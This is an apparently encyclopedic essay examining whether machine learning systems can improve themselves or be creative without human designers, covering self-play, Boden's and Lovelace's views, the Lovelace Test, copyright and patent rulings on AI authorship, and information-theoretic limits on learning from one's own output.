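# Whether machine learning systems can improve themselves or be creative without human designers

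## The two claims and what human designers supply

In machine learning, people train a program on examples or experience instead of writing out the steps of a task. The best-known systems today are neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Sceptics often claim both that a neural network cannot improve itself from its own resources and that it cannot originate creative work. If both claims are right, credit for any improvement or creativity the system shows belongs to the people who build and use it. The dispute is older than neural networks. Ada Lovelace denied in 1843 that a mechanical computer could originate anything, and Alan Turing answered her in 1950.

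### How people train a neural network

A neural network is a web of simple computing units called neurons. The units are usually arranged in layers, as George Musser describes in Scientific American's *Machine Learning Gets a Bit More Humanlike* (2019). The first layer takes in data, such as the pixels of a picture, the middle layers combine numbers arithmetically, and the last layer gives an output, such as the label "cat". Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. The plan of layers and connections is the network's architecture.

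Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs. Engineers collect pictures that people have labelled, and they set the weights at random. They feed in a picture, and a formula, the objective, turns the difference between the network's label and the right one into a single number, the error. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and the training program makes that change. For a weight w and an error L the step is

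w ← w − η × dL/dw

where η is a small number that sets how far each step goes. If raising the weight a little would raise the error, the formula lowers the weight. Then comes the next picture. An untrained network does no better than a coin toss at this task. After perhaps 10,000 examples, by Musser's account, it does as well as a person looking at the same pictures, and it can also sort pictures that were not in its training set.

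A language model learns from text in much the same way. Its objective is to predict the next word, and since the text already contains that word, nobody has to label the data. This first stage produces a base model, which companies then train further for particular tasks.

An engineer can hand-code a program to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) using the minimax rule, which looks ahead through the possible continuations and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. The tutorial *Tic-Tac-Toe* points out that such a program plays the same way against everyone and cannot exploit a weak opponent's mistakes, because it learns nothing from experience. An engineer who instead trains a program specifies what counts as success and how the numbers should change. The program's way of playing is then spread across those numbers, and perhaps nobody can put it into words.

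The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan builds an argument on this difference in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*. He holds that a person or computer that merely follows somebody else's list of if-then instructions is not creative, because whoever wrote the list must have had all the interesting outputs in mind. Nobody writes such a list for a neural network, so the novelty need not come from the engineers. The conclusion about networks seems right as far as it goes, but the premise about lists is too strong. Someone who writes a minimax program has no particular game in mind and may well lose to it. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) similarly argues in *Computer Models of Creativity* that there would be no bugs if programmers could tell a program explicitly what to do. Written rules and trained networks can both surprise their makers, so surprise alone cannot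 settle who deserves the credit.

### Three meanings of "cannot improve itself"

The strongest version of the first claim is that training a network on its own outputs, such as games, answers or judgments, would not improve it and might make it worse. A weaker version is that a program cannot redesign learning systems, for instance by finding a better architecture than people have found. The weakest is only that an AI system cannot build its successor without anyone directing the work.

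The version that denies even the smallest achievement is the strongest because it rules out the most. One clear example of a system that gains from its own outputs refutes it. The modest version is consistent with any number of such examples, as long as a person still set the goal or checked the result.

People who report on "recursive self-improvement", a process in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build a better one still, often switch between these versions. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report of September 2026, found that the leading companies do not share a definition. Some count any feedback from an AI system on improving a model, while others require the AI to work towards that goal fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement in the loose sense is not new. John Thickstun,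 a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic now says that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", under human supervision. If accurate, that figure suggests that AI systems contribute to their successors, but it does not show that they can build them without human direction.

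### Creativity, and two ways of denying it

The word "creative" can describe people, processes or products. Most definitions start from the product, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). What psychologists call the standard definition has two conditions, which *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026, preprint) gives as originality and effectiveness. The product must be new, and it must be useful, apt or valuable in some way. Newness alone is not enough, since a random string of letters may be new but has no value.

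In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden adds a third condition, surprise, and distinguishes two kinds of newness. An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the one who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl came up with the idea herself, but Shakespeare had it first, so it is only P-creative. A computer program's results can also be P-creative only. The BACON programs, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began in the 1970s, derived Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion from experimental data that scientists had used centuries earlier.

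Boden also separates three ways in which new ideas arise:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. When Dickens described Scrooge with a run of seven adjectives, he used a possibility that English grammar had always allowed.
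- Transformational creativity changes the space itself. Chemists had taken organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms, and on that assumption benzene could not be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the assumption.

There is no sharp line between exploratory and transformational creativity. Boden concedes that any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. The common claim that machines only explore and never transform depends on that judgment as well as on the facts.

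The second claim also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form says that nothing a neural network produces is both new and valuable. The weak form says that its products may be both, but that the novelty is not the network's own. Boden regards the strong form as a mistaken factual claim about computers and the weak form as a philosophical question without a clear answer. Pearson and colleagues describe a common defence of the weak form, which traces the intentions behind an AI system's work to the programmers, the people who selected the training data and the users who wrote the prompts. They reply that none of these people can accurately foresee what a large model will produce. This is a good reply to the claim that the programmers intended a given poem. It works less well against the weaker claim that they supplied most of what went into it, because a person can supply a great deal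 without foreseeing the result.

### The six human inputs in one small case

People may supply six inputs to a learning system: the goal, the verifier, the training data, the architecture and learning rule, the search procedure, and the choice of which results to keep. The verifier, which determines whether an output is right or good, may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a test program, a person or another model.

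The code published as *Reinforcement Learning in Tic-Tac-Toe* is small enough to show all six. It follows an example from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto on reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The program learns noughts and crosses by self-play, that is, by playing against a copy of itself. In place of a neural network it has a table that gives every position a value: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or a loss, and 0.5 for everything else at the start. On each turn it makes the move that leads to the highest value, except that one time in ten, by default, it moves at random. After each move that it picked for its value, it corrects the table:

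V(s) ← V(s) + α × [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of the earlier position, V(s′) is the value of the later one, and α is a small step size. If α is 0.1 and a position with value 0.5 leads to a win, its value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. When a later game reaches that position from another one with value 0.5, the earlier position's value rises to 0.505. Over many games, these small updates carry the effect of the win back to the opening positions.

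| Human input | In the noughts-and-crosses program |
|---|---|
| Goal | To win. The programmer scored a draw no higher than a loss. |
| Verifier | The rules of the game, which the programmer wrote into the code. |
| Training data | Nothing from people. The program produces its own games. |
| Architecture and learning rule | The table and the correction formula, both from the textbook. |
| Search procedure | The highest-valued move, with a random one mixed in. |
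| Choice of results to keep | The programmer decides when to stop and which table to use. |

Sutton and Barto leave their readers to work out what self-play would do to such a learner. One published solution, in a set of notes titled *Introduction*, argues without testing it that both sides would eventually learn the best strategy. The scoring of draws matters to this argument, because if a draw scores 0, the same as a defeat, training does not reward the learner for drawing a game it would otherwise lose.

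Even so, the program can improve without seeing any human games. Whether it improves "from its own resources" depends on whether the rules of the game count as its own. A sceptic would say that humans supplied the rules and that all the improvement comes from them. An opponent would answer that the rules only determine who won, and that no one told the program which moves lead to a win. Both descriptions are accurate. The same disagreement arises on a larger scale with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by self-play, using a neural network instead of the table.

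The noughts and crosses program has little room to be creative. Boden uses the game as an example of an exhausted space, in which people have already made every possible move countless times, so a good move can be new only to the program. Chess and Go leave far more room. The choice of task, which a person also makes, therefore limits how creative a system could be.

### Taking inputs away

"Without human designers" can therefore mean different things, depending on which inputs people withdrew and which they left in place. Donald Michie's noughts-and-crosses machine of 1961, built from 304 matchboxes, learned from games against human opponents. Self-play removes the opponents but leaves the other five human inputs. The BACON programs found their laws without help, but their designers had supplied the goal by telling them to look for mathematical relations in the data, starting with the simplest.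 Boden reports the objection that the real breakthrough of the early physicists was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all. In Karl Sims's graphics program of 1991, people served as the verifier. The program mutates its own image-making code and displays twelve pictures, and a person picks the one or two that will breed. Sims left this choice to people because he did not know which visual qualities to favour.

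Engineers sometimes automate only part of what they supply. In 2017, Scientific American reports, Chelsea Finn of the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues had a program find good starting weights for a network. The program trains the network on five pictures, one for each of five breeds of dog, and tests it on another. Then it resets the network to its starting weights and adjusts them to improve the next attempt. It repeats this with cats, cars and hats. The resulting network can learn a new five-way sorting task from very few examples. The program found starting weights that engineers would otherwise have set at random, but people still chose the tasks, the layers and the rule for adjusting those weights.

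People do not begin from nothing either. In Boden's account, they normally get their conceptual spaces from their culture or peer group. Langland-Hassan observes that human artists, too, learn entirely from the work of others, and he mentions Bob Dylan's debt to Woody Guthrie. Any rule that says a system can't be creative because others supplied its training would also rule out Dylan. But Dylan decided what to write and which songs to throw away, and people still do much of that for most AI systems. The comparison therefore suggests that the source of the training data matters less than who sets the goal and chooses the results.

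Boden would allow some doubt about whether her schoolgirl was creative even if an adult had only talked around the subject with the girl, encouraging figures of speech and mentioning one or two of the key ideas. The same question about prompting arises for a chatbot.

The claims come in several versions, which need different kinds of evidence. A self-play experiment can refute the view that a system gains nothing from its own outputs, but finding out whether AI systems could build their successors undirected requires examining who sets the tasks inside the laboratories. Mathematical arguments can show when a system must stop gaining from its own outputs, but their assumptions may not hold for real systems. Judges' ratings are evidence of whether a poem or design is new and valuable to those judges, but checking whether the system copied it requires a comparison with the training data. A report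 of a new proof or molecule can establish H-creativity if nobody finds an earlier source, though one success is little evidence of how many failures were discarded. Whether the novelty is the system's own depends partly on what "own" requires, which no experiment can decide.

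## Philosophical arguments: being creative and being used creatively

### Lovelace, Turing and surprise

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In the last note she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

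The philosophers Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, take Lovelace to mean that a program can only give back what its memory or code already contains. That reading seems too narrow. Elsewhere in her notes on the Analytical Engine, Lovelace says that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. She also hoped it would remove errors from tables of the moon's motion on which human calculators disagreed. She therefore expected new results, but denied that the engine could come up with the method or anticipate a mathematical truth without one.

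Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in the paper that introduced the imitation game, or Turing test, in which a judge puts written questions to a computer and a person and tries to tell them apart. He said she could speak only for the machines she knew. He then took up two variants of her objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from a seed that a teacher planted. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought his opponents assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

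Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs from earlier ones. The program shows why surprise is a weak test of creativity, since its output is unpredictable but nobody would call it creative.

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, argues that surprise, which Lovelace never mentioned, is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something. Many unrecognised artists break with accepted norms and surprise no one. Someone who follows instructions exactly may still astonish an audience, because the person who wrote them designed them to have that effect. In a 1951 radio broadcast, Turing said he would be inclined to credit a machine with originating something if its program led it to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated. But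 a toddler isn't original merely because an attentive mother cannot anticipate what the child will do.

Delacroix separates trivial surprises, which happen because people can store and process only so much information, from surprises that make people question how they understand themselves or the world. The surprises Turing attributed to his own hasty sums are trivial. Delacroix sets two further conditions on originating something. Other people must take up the work, and its maker must be able to question and change its own starting rules. A pupil who has mastered long division can work alone but does not meet the second condition.

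The first condition implies, awkwardly, that a painter whose canvases burn unseen has originated nothing. Some machines may also meet it. Langland-Hassan cites a study by Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that human players of the board game Go made better and more varied moves after strong Go programs appeared. If that counts as having a future, Delacroix's case against machines depends on the second condition, the ability to change the rules.

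### Learning machines and rule-following

Turing gave his better reply to Lovelace at the end of his paper. He suggested that engineers could write a simple program that imitates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then teach it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside. This seems to conflict with Lovelace's claim that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, because the teacher does not know how to order the result. The training of neural networks fits Turing's description fairly well.

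Turing compared the design of the child machine to heredity and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection, so people would still supply the architecture and choose among the results. But he also argued that, as a rough limit, a teacher using only rewards and punishments can pass on no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A pupil who hears only "right" or "wrong" has to come up with the answers somehow, and the verifier does not contain them in any usable form.

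Turing expected readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation describe everything it will ever do and so seem unable to change. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. In a neural network, for example, training changes the weights but not the formula for correcting them.

In *What is Creativity?*, Hertzmann, a researcher who also paints, asks readers to imagine an employee who knows no Spanish but writes a Spanish poem by following detailed instructions, some of which involve rolling dice. Critics love the poem. Most people would say that the employee was not creative, and Hertzmann argues that all computers work the same way, by following instructions.

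Hertzmann's example fits Langland-Hassan's point that following somebody else's instructions is not creative, but nobody writes the instructions in a trained network. If the employee's instructions had also come from an automatic process that adjusted millions of numbers until the results resembled good Spanish verse, the employee would still deserve no credit, and there would be no hidden poet to credit. The credit could then go to the people who set up the process, the poets whose verse went into it, or the set of instructions as a whole, and the example does not help to choose between them.

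### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried in 2001 to turn Lovelace's remark into something people could check. They complained that the Turing test rewards trickery, since programmers who do well at it know that they have merely fooled the judges. Their alternative depends on what the designer can explain. According to *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) and *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), an artificial agent passes if it meets three conditions:

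1. It produces some output.
2. The output results from processes that the agent could repeat, so a chance fault in the hardware would not count.
3. The designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output by appeal to its architecture, its knowledge base and its core functions.

The third condition made sense for handwritten programs, where the knowledge base was a list of facts and rules that a designer had typed in, but it is hard to apply to a trained network. When a language model writes a poem, the engineers have the architecture, every weight, the prompt and the random numbers used to pick each word, so in principle they can rerun the calculation and get the same poem. If that counts as explaining the poem, no network can pass, however good its work. If the engineers must explain in ordinary terms why one word followed another,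 they usually can't, and then almost any output passes, including spelling mistakes and wrong sums.

The verdict would also change as researchers learn more about the insides of networks, so a poem that passed this year could fail next year even though the poem itself was the same. Most people would not say that a human poet had stopped being creative because neuroscientists had worked out how her brain produced a line. Langland-Hassan makes the related point that most scientific accounts of the mind hold that human behaviour also has lawlike physical causes, and few people think this determinism undermines human creativity.

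*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) considers generative networks closer to passing the test than older programs, because no expert stands behind their output. It adds the condition that the system must be able to tell itself apart from others, above all its creator, and claim the work as its own. This is easy to satisfy if only behaviour counts, since engineers can train a chatbot to say "I wrote this". But if the condition requires a real sense of self, it raises the problem of machine consciousness, which the original test could avoid.

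Mark Riedl proposed a different version of the Lovelace test in 2014, now known as Lovelace 2.0. An evaluator asks the agent for a kind of work that meets certain requirements, such as a story containing particular elements. With several evaluators, the agent's score is the average number of challenges it passes. This version works for any system, but it no longer has much to do with Lovelace's remark. The evaluator sets the goal and verifies the result, and the test does not address where the method came from.

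### The case for intentional agency

Many philosophers think creativity depends on how a work came about, so tests of the output alone can't show whether its maker was creative. Berys Gaut gives an example that Pearson and colleagues treat as one of the strongest. You knock over some paints in a studio, and they spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful picture. The picture is original and valuable, but you were not creative, because it came about by luck. Gaut similarly denies that a tree is creative when it grows an elegant canopy, because it has no beliefs or desires and so isn't acting at all.

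Pearson and colleagues call the requirement behind these judgments the intentional agency condition: only something that acts on its own conscious intentions can be creative. Stokes and Paul defend it with an argument about praise, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To call someone creative is to praise them.
2. Praise is appropriate only for those who are responsible for what they did.
3. Only an agent who acts intentionally is responsible in this way.
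4. It is not clear that AI programs are agents of this kind.
5. So it is not clear that they are creative.

Some critics of machine creativity point out that snowflakes and sand dunes are new and beautiful, but nobody thinks that water or wind deserves credit for them. The psychologist Mark Runco goes further and calls what AI systems produce "pseudo-creativity".

Every premise has its critics. Some object to the first because people call the designer of an ingenious instrument of torture creative without admiring him for it. Stokes and Paul could reply that people at least admire his ingenuity. Some philosophers challenge the fourth by following Daniel Dennett, who held that it is legitimate to attribute intentions to anything whose behaviour such attributions predict well. In this sense, a chess program "wants" to protect its queen, whether or not it is conscious. But defenders of the condition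 mean conscious intentions, so the two sides may be using "intention" differently. The philosopher Tom McClelland calls the result a stalemate.

Human artists also pose a problem for the condition. Langland-Hassan quotes Paul Simon, who says he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say, and Neil Young, who stops writing as soon as he notices himself thinking. If their best lines arrive unintended, it seems that creativity can't require an intention behind each line. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the condition, but not against a milder one, since Young sat down meaning to write a song and decided when to stop and start again. Xie (2025), in *Human Creativity and AI*, similarly suggests that the demand for intention may be compatible with the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's view that creativity is spontaneous, if the intention shapes the project and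 the spontaneity comes during the work. The milder requirement is still a problem for a chatbot, which usually starts because a user asked it to.

### Tuning and ability

Langland-Hassan's own answer to Gaut is that an outcome can be neither intended nor accidental. When someone strums a guitar that has been tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise. The guitar has no intentions, but the harmony is not a fluke. Similarly, he argues, training tunes the millions of weights in a neural network, and genes and experience have tuned Neil Young, so what either produces is not an accident even when nobody intended it.

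Reliability distinguishes a trained network from spilled paint. The paint would almost certainly make a mess the next time, while the network would write another passable poem. But reliability is too broad a test of creativity, because a guitar would also pass it, and listeners credit the people who tuned and strummed it. The comparison shows that an output can be reliable without being intended, but it leaves open whether the novelty belongs to the instrument or the player, which is the question that matters for AI.

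Pearson and colleagues also object that one harmonious output does not show that a system is well tuned, since it might be a fluke. They add that a system could express its tuning perfectly by producing the same picture again and again. Langland-Hassan treats the link between creativity and praise as a side effect of people liking to praise artists. Pearson and colleagues consider this explanation hasty, because people also seem to express approval when they call an AI system creative.

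One proposal is that creativity is an ability. A system is creative if its internal organisation makes it capable of repeatedly producing new and valuable things in a way that is neither random nor formulaic. A monkey that types a good poem by chance lacks this ability. Emily Brontë had it although she published only one novel, because *Wuthering Heights* took a long series of smaller creative steps, and her careful planning gives readers good reason to think that she could have written another. On this account, intentions are evidence of creativity, as are repeated success, the ability to explain one's choices and the ability to adapt when something goes wrong, but none of these is necessary. The account also keeps a weak form of approval, since people can approve of a system's creative ability without holding that the system deserves anything.

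This seems to be the best of the replies, and people can test it by asking for a second poem, and a hundredth, and seeing whether quality and variety hold up. Three doubts remain. The first concerns the account's motivation, which is partly that more and more people describe AI as creative. Pearson and colleagues support this with counts of the phrase "creative AI" in books and news, but they admit that some of these uses may come from people denying that AI is creative. Others may mean AI for creative work, as "creative software" means software for designers. The counts are therefore weak evidence of what people believe.

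Pearson and colleagues also attribute the variety of AI output partly to human input, which they say continually modifies the weights. Companies do retrain their models, but the weights of a model in use normally stay fixed between updates. If the same prompt gives two different poems, the usual reason is that the program picks among likely words partly at random. Chance therefore supplies some of the variety, but the poems need not be random as a whole, since the weights determine which words are likely.

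The last doubt is whether the ability belongs to the chatbot alone or to the chatbot and its user together. Pearson and colleagues give the example of a user who interrupts a chatbot's story to say that it isn't creative, after which the chatbot tries something else. They count this as a sign that the system can adapt. But the user noticed that the story was dull, so the two together may be able to produce good stories even if the chatbot alone would have continued the dull one.

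### Whether foresight decides who gets the credit

The usual argument against crediting the programmers, data curators and prompters is that none of them foresaw the output. Pearson and colleagues add that prompts are typically short and that some image services use a language model to rewrite them before the image model receives them, which further reduces the user's contribution. They accept that this may be different for an artist who builds a small model on chosen material and also writes the prompts.

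Human artists can deserve credit for work they didn't foresee, so the arguments above are wrong to assume that credit requires foresight. Hertzmann usually begins a painting with a vague idea, notices something different and often better emerging, and follows that instead. The less he could have predicted the result, the more creative the work feels to him. Prompters likewise don't lose all claim to an image just because they didn't foresee it. Foresight doesn't make a work creative either, since a forger who copies a Vermeer knows exactly how the canvas will look but creates nothing new.

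A machine also does not deserve credit for a result just because nobody foresaw it. The Mandelbrot set is an endlessly intricate shape that a computer can draw from a single equation. Hertzmann points out that surely nobody, including Benoit Mandelbrot, could have predicted these images from the mathematics, yet people do not call the equation creative. It is better to ask what each party contributed.

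### Four questions about who did what

The idea of being used creatively is very old. Bozenhard, in *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, describes how the ancient Greeks regarded their poets as a medium through which the Muses spoke. In Plato's dialogue *Ion*, Socrates says that poets can compose properly only what the Muse impels them to compose. Homer was certainly conscious, and on this view he still originated nothing, because somebody else supplied the poem. Consciousness is therefore not enough for creativity, whether or not it is necessary. The rest depends on who did what, and four questions help to find out:

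- Who chose the goal?
- Who made the choices that give the work its value?
- Who recognised that value?
- What would change if someone replaced the person, or replaced the system?

These are mostly questions of fact, which researchers can answer by examining prompts, drafts and saved outputs, or by running experiments that swap one user or model for another. The second question takes some judgment, because critics first have to say what is good about the work. If they admire an image in a poem, anyone can then check whether it was already in the prompt. The third question covers more than final approval, because a writer who crosses out nine lines and keeps the tenth has shaped the poem by recognising something in that line.

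A camera is a clear case of something people use creatively. The photographer chooses the subject, the moment and the angle, and picks the best print. A similar camera would produce nearly the same picture. A ghostwriter is a harder case, because the publisher chooses the topic and decides whether to accept the book, but the ghostwriter chooses nearly every word. Ghostwriters can be creative even though publishers use them, so an AI system could be both a tool and a creator.

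### Three cases

Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, for a poem of about twelve lines on whether AI is really creative, to show at a conference. He chose the topic, length and purpose, and GPT-4 wrote every line, including the rhymes and images such as a spark igniting "in silicon and code". He judged the poem good enough to print, though he concedes that a professional poet would probably think it quite bad. GPT-4 would probably have written a similar poem for anyone who typed the same request, and a weaker model would have written a worse one, whoever asked.

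So most of the poem's modest value came from the system, including whatever it had learned from the human poets in its training data. There is less evidence that the system recognised that value. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain its choices, its answer described an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymes AABB. Human artists also misdescribe how they work, so the error doesn't prove that nothing inside the model tracked the rhymes, but it does make the explanation poor evidence that the model knew what it was doing.

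The second case is *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won Jason Allen the digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen made the picture with the image generator Midjourney. He told the US Copyright Office that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times, and he then edited and enlarged the result with other software. He chose the goal and rejected hundreds of pictures, while Midjourney produced the figures, the light and most of the composition. Replacing Allen with someone of different taste would have changed the result a great deal. Replacing Midjourney would also have changed the picture, but Allen would presumably have kept going until he found one he liked.

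Judging how much Allen contributed requires knowing whether the pictures followed his instructions. The number of prompts does not settle this, because a person can try 624 times without gaining any control over the result. Someone could test it by entering the same prompts again with different random numbers. If the qualities that impressed the judges kept appearing, Allen's words were responsible for much of them. Otherwise, he contributed mainly by choosing, as people did with Karl Sims's image-breeding program. Choosing pictures is a real and often creative contribution, but it is different from making them.

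In the third case, the system picks its own problem. Programs did this long before language models. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that chose which mathematical ideas to pursue. It started from about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb, and it arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known both for a long time, so the results were at best P-creative, meaning new only to the program. Nobody told AM to look for primes, but Lenat had written the rules for what counted as interesting, which determined what it explored, and he was the one who knew which of its results mattered.

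If someone tells a language model to find a question worth answering and answer it, a person has still set the goal, though a very general one. But a doctoral student may get the same instruction from a supervisor and can still be creative. How the system responds when the work goes badly would be better evidence of whether it is creative. Hertzmann says that he and many other people set out to solve one problem and end up publishing on another, because they work out the problem and the solution together. He contrasts this with winning at Go, where the goal stays fixed.

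A record of the run could show whether the system dropped its first question for a better one it found, and whether the reason it gave fits what it did. If it did this repeatedly, under different operators and without anyone selecting the good runs, the operators would have contributed little beyond starting it. The system's developers might still have contributed a lot if they had trained it on human judgments of which problems are interesting.

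Someone who holds strictly to the intentional agency condition could accept all of these findings and still say that the system was not creative, because it was not conscious. The four questions can't settle that objection, but the objection no longer supports the claim that the creativity must belong to the people involved. If the system alone made the choices that give a work its value, its lack of consciousness does not make those choices someone else's. A strict believer in the condition should then conclude that the work is new and valuable but that nobody was creative in producing it.

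### What courts and patent offices have decided

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has brought the best-known cases about machine authors and inventors. He applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2023. The court of appeals agreed in March 2025, relying mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act. Under the Act, an author can own property, has a lifetime that determines how long the copyright lasts, and may leave heirs, none of which fits a machine. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the system, but the judges declined to consider this because he had not raised it in time.

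American copyright law requires a work to have a small amount of creativity. The judges did not have to decide whether the Creativity Machine had supplied any, because they held that an author must be human.

In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. People can still claim their own work where it remains visible in the output, creative changes they make afterwards, and a creative selection or arrangement of the pieces. Like Hertzmann, the Office did not require artists to foresee the result. Responding to a comparison with Jackson Pollock, who could not predict exactly where his paint would land, it said that the test is the artist's degree of control over the work. The Office had already refused to register Allen's picture in 2023, after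 he declined to give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney generated. The refusal means that his prompts did not make him the author of those parts, not that he was uncreative in working towards them or that Midjourney was the author.

Thaler also sought patents in several countries for a food container and a flashing warning light, and named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against him in 2022, because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual" and the judges took that to mean a human being. The European Patent Office also refused. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine the substance of applications. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an application that instead named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

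These decisions are about who may be named on a form and own the rights, so they are poor evidence about who, or what, was creative. For example, in December 2023 the UK Supreme Court assumed that Thaler's account was true and that DABUS had made the inventions by itself. The court still held that DABUS could not be an inventor under the Patents Act 1977, because an inventor must be a person.

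## Mathematical arguments about learning from one's own output

One argument that a neural network cannot improve itself is mathematical. A system that trains only on its own output receives no new information from outside, so it seems that it cannot contain more information at the end than it did at the start. The theorem behind this argument is correct, but people disagree about how much it implies.

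### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose M is something a learner wants to know, X is the data it has about M, and Y is anything it computes from X, perhaps with the help of random numbers. If Y depends on M only through X, then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

Here I(M; X), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that X gives about M. This is the data processing inequality, and the proof is short. The information that X and Y jointly give about M splits in two ways:

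I(M; X) + I(M; Y | X) = I(M; Y) + I(M; X | Y)

The second term on the left is zero because Y adds no information about M once X is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(M; Y) cannot exceed I(M; X).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports the result. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the result. If a second person relays the report with the same accuracy, the relayed message is right 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. To get more than 0.53 bits, someone would have to look at the coin, because thinking harder about the witness's report adds no information about the toss.

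In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) applies the inequality to language models. If a model has failed to learn something about the world, it cannot learn it by training on its own samples, because they cannot supply the missing information. For example, a chatbot with no access to the news cannot learn last night's lottery numbers by training on its own output.

But the inequality limits information, which is different from skill. The number 8,051 is 83 times 97. Writing down the factors adds no information, because the number already determines them, but it is still useful to anyone who needs them. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether either player can force a win from a given position, so by Shannon's measure, someone who has read the rules has nothing left to learn about that. The inequality therefore sets an upper limit, and a learner that has done little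 computing may be far below it.

### What limited computation changes

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, begin with AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero that also learned by self-play. AlphaZero started with a short program and the rules of the game, and ended up with megabytes of weights that let it play better than any person. By the classical measures of information, it learned almost nothing. They think this shows that those measures are wrong for a learner with limited computation, and they propose another, epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

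To define it, take some data X and a time limit T, and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. Writing down the program takes |P| bits. Recording the data with the program's help takes a further log₂ 1/P(X) bits on average. Let P* be the program with the smallest total:

P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, the length of that program. The second term is the time-bounded entropy. Roughly, epiplexity measures the patterns that a learner can extract in the time allowed, and the entropy measures what still looks random to it. A string such as 01010101 is low in both, while a long series of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity.

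Because both quantities depend on the time limit, computation can increase them. Finzi and colleagues prove this for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has k bits and the string has n, the entropy for a fast observer rises by roughly n − k bits. A generator that turns 256 bits into a million creates nearly a million bits that the observer cannot predict, although the Shannon entropy stays at 256 bits. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

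This theorem does little to support the reply, because the new bits are noise. Finzi and colleagues also prove that a generator's output has almost no epiplexity. Their theorem about useful structure is much weaker. Under a similar assumption, it shows that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which is slow, and it gives no example. The claim that computation can create something worth learning therefore rests mainly on their experiments.

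In one experiment, researchers trained language models to predict how cellular automata change. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The models were given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. With rule 15, they learned the pattern quickly and there was little more to find. With rule 30, they made no progress because the result looked like noise. With rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps. So computation can create structure to learn, but it may also create noise or something trivial, and in this case people chose the rules.

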